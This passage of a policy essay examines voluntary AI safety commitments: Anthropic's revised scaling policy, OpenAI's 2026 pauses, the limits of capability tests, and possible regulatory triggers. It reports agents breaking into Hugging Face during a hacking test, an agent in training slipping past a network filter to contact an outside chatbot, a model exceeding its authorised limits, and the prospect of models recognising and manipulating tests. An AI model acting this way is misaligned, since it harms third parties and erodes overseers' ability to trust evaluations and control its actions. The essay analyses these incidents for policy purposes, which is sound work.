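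Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do useful safety research. An executive made the same point to TIME, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Han and colleagues' race model predicts the same outcome.

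Anthropic's old pledge was weaker than many people thought. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent protection. They say Anthropic gave the impression that the pledge was binding and failed to correct that impression.

The new policy keeps the existing safeguards. Anthropic must also publish a list of safety goals, which it describes as public but not binding, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It now presents many of the stricter measures as recommendations for the whole industry.

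Williams and Freund, who write for the research centre GovAI, at first disliked the change. They still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model that poses unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit pledge would have attracted more criticism than publishing a worrying report. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own frameworks without adding any transparency. Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and its risk reports require outside review only in narrow circumstances.

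On balance, however, they prefer an honest revision to a promise Anthropic wouldn't keep. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a costly pause. They add that if the real problem is that no company can act alone, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation.

Anthropic withdrew the pledge before the situation it feared had arisen, so it did not break a promise. The company had already done some costly safety work without a legal fallback. In May 2025, before the EU's duties applied, it introduced stricter protections against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, which it says came at a reasonable cost. But it gave up the commitment that could have made it fall behind its competitors. This suggests that conviction and concern for reputation can lead companies to do a good deal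 of safety work, but not work that seriously threatens their competitive position.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI paused work several times in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August.

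On 20 September, an agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

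No voluntary target with a fallback forced OpenAI to do any of this, and a company that delays loses ground to competitors that keep working. But safety may not have been its only motive. Customers won't want a model that exceeds its instructions, and a company whose agents break into other people's computers may face lawsuits. Since August, the European Commission has also been able to restrict a model that breaches the AI Act. All of these pressures gave OpenAI reasons to pause, so we can't tell from the pauses how much it would do without them.

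OpenAI also decided how long each pause would last. It said it would resume the work it stopped in September once it was confident in additional safeguards, a condition outsiders had no clear way to verify. Still, an incident gives a company a more obvious reason to stop than an ambiguous test result does, though this helps only if people can recover from the first serious incident.

### Why dangerous abilities are hard to measure

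A fallback for AI developers would need a trigger. The obvious candidate is a test of whether a model is dangerous, but the results can be inconclusive. Anthropic's models, for example, now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't use those tests to argue that the risk is low. Passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high either, because making a biological weapon takes more than knowledge.

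A test like this would make a poor trigger. Suppose it flags 95 percent of unsafe models and 70 percent of safe ones, and a flagged model has a 50 percent chance of triggering a fallback that costs the developer 100. Making a model safe lowers its chance of being flagged by only 25 percentage points, so a developer would have reason to spend only up to 12.5 (0.25 × 0.5 × 100) on safety to avoid the fallback. With a perfect test, the limit would be 50.

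Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get stronger evidence on biological risk, but more powerful models are available before such studies finish. A result can also go out of date even if the model stays the same, because developers and users find new tools and techniques that make it more capable. Most of the twelve frameworks contain little or nothing about how often the company will repeat its tests, but Naver, a South Korean company, promises a new evaluation every three months, or sooner if performance increases sixfold.

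Models may also behave differently when tested. Anthropic says it can't guarantee that its safeguards against sabotage will remain adequate, because AI may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. Some European carmakers used software that recognised the official emissions test, but engineers had to install it. An AI model might learn to recognise a test without its developer intending or knowing it. And if AI systems do much of the risk assessment, as Anthropic expects as they become more capable, the evidence may become unreliable.

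Finally, developers can change what they measure. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026. Frequent revision makes sense when the technology changes this fast, but a law that relied on a company's own thresholds would have to specify which version applied and who could change it.

### Which commitments could carry a trigger

The commitment to publish safety reports is the easiest to enforce. A regulator could require a report before each major release and list what it must contain. Releasing a model without a complete report would trigger the mandatory fallback. xAI's release of Grok 4 without its promised test results would have been easy to detect. The regulator would still need other ways to judge the quality of the tests.

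The mandatory fallback could also now depend on whether an independent auditor has completed an audit. G42 already promises yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework. Anthropic promises roughly yearly reviews too, but these cover whether it followed its procedures, not whether the procedures worked. Making the fallback depend on an auditor's judgment of whether a model is safe would be premature, because auditors have no agreed method for judging this.

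Incident reporting can have a deadline, as it already does under California's law, but it is hard to decide when the time limit should start. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on the 16th, but OpenAI concluded only on the 20th that its own agents had probably carried it out. A time limit that ran from the developer's discovery would have started four days after the victim disclosed the attack, and would reward a company for not investigating. A late or missing report, rather than the incident itself, should trigger the mandatory fallback, because companies that expect punishment for every incident will report fewer of them.

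The security of model weights is harder to verify. An inspector could confirm in private that a company limits access and watches for insider threats, but could not easily tell whether those measures would stop a foreign intelligence service.

A promise to keep risk "acceptable", or to pause when a model becomes too dangerous, can't yet support an automatic fallback. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would accept. Their plans for preventing a loss of control over AI had a median score of 6 percent, and Stelling and colleagues found that these plans mostly described research still to be done. An official could still order a pause on such evidence, but the developer could dispute that judgement.
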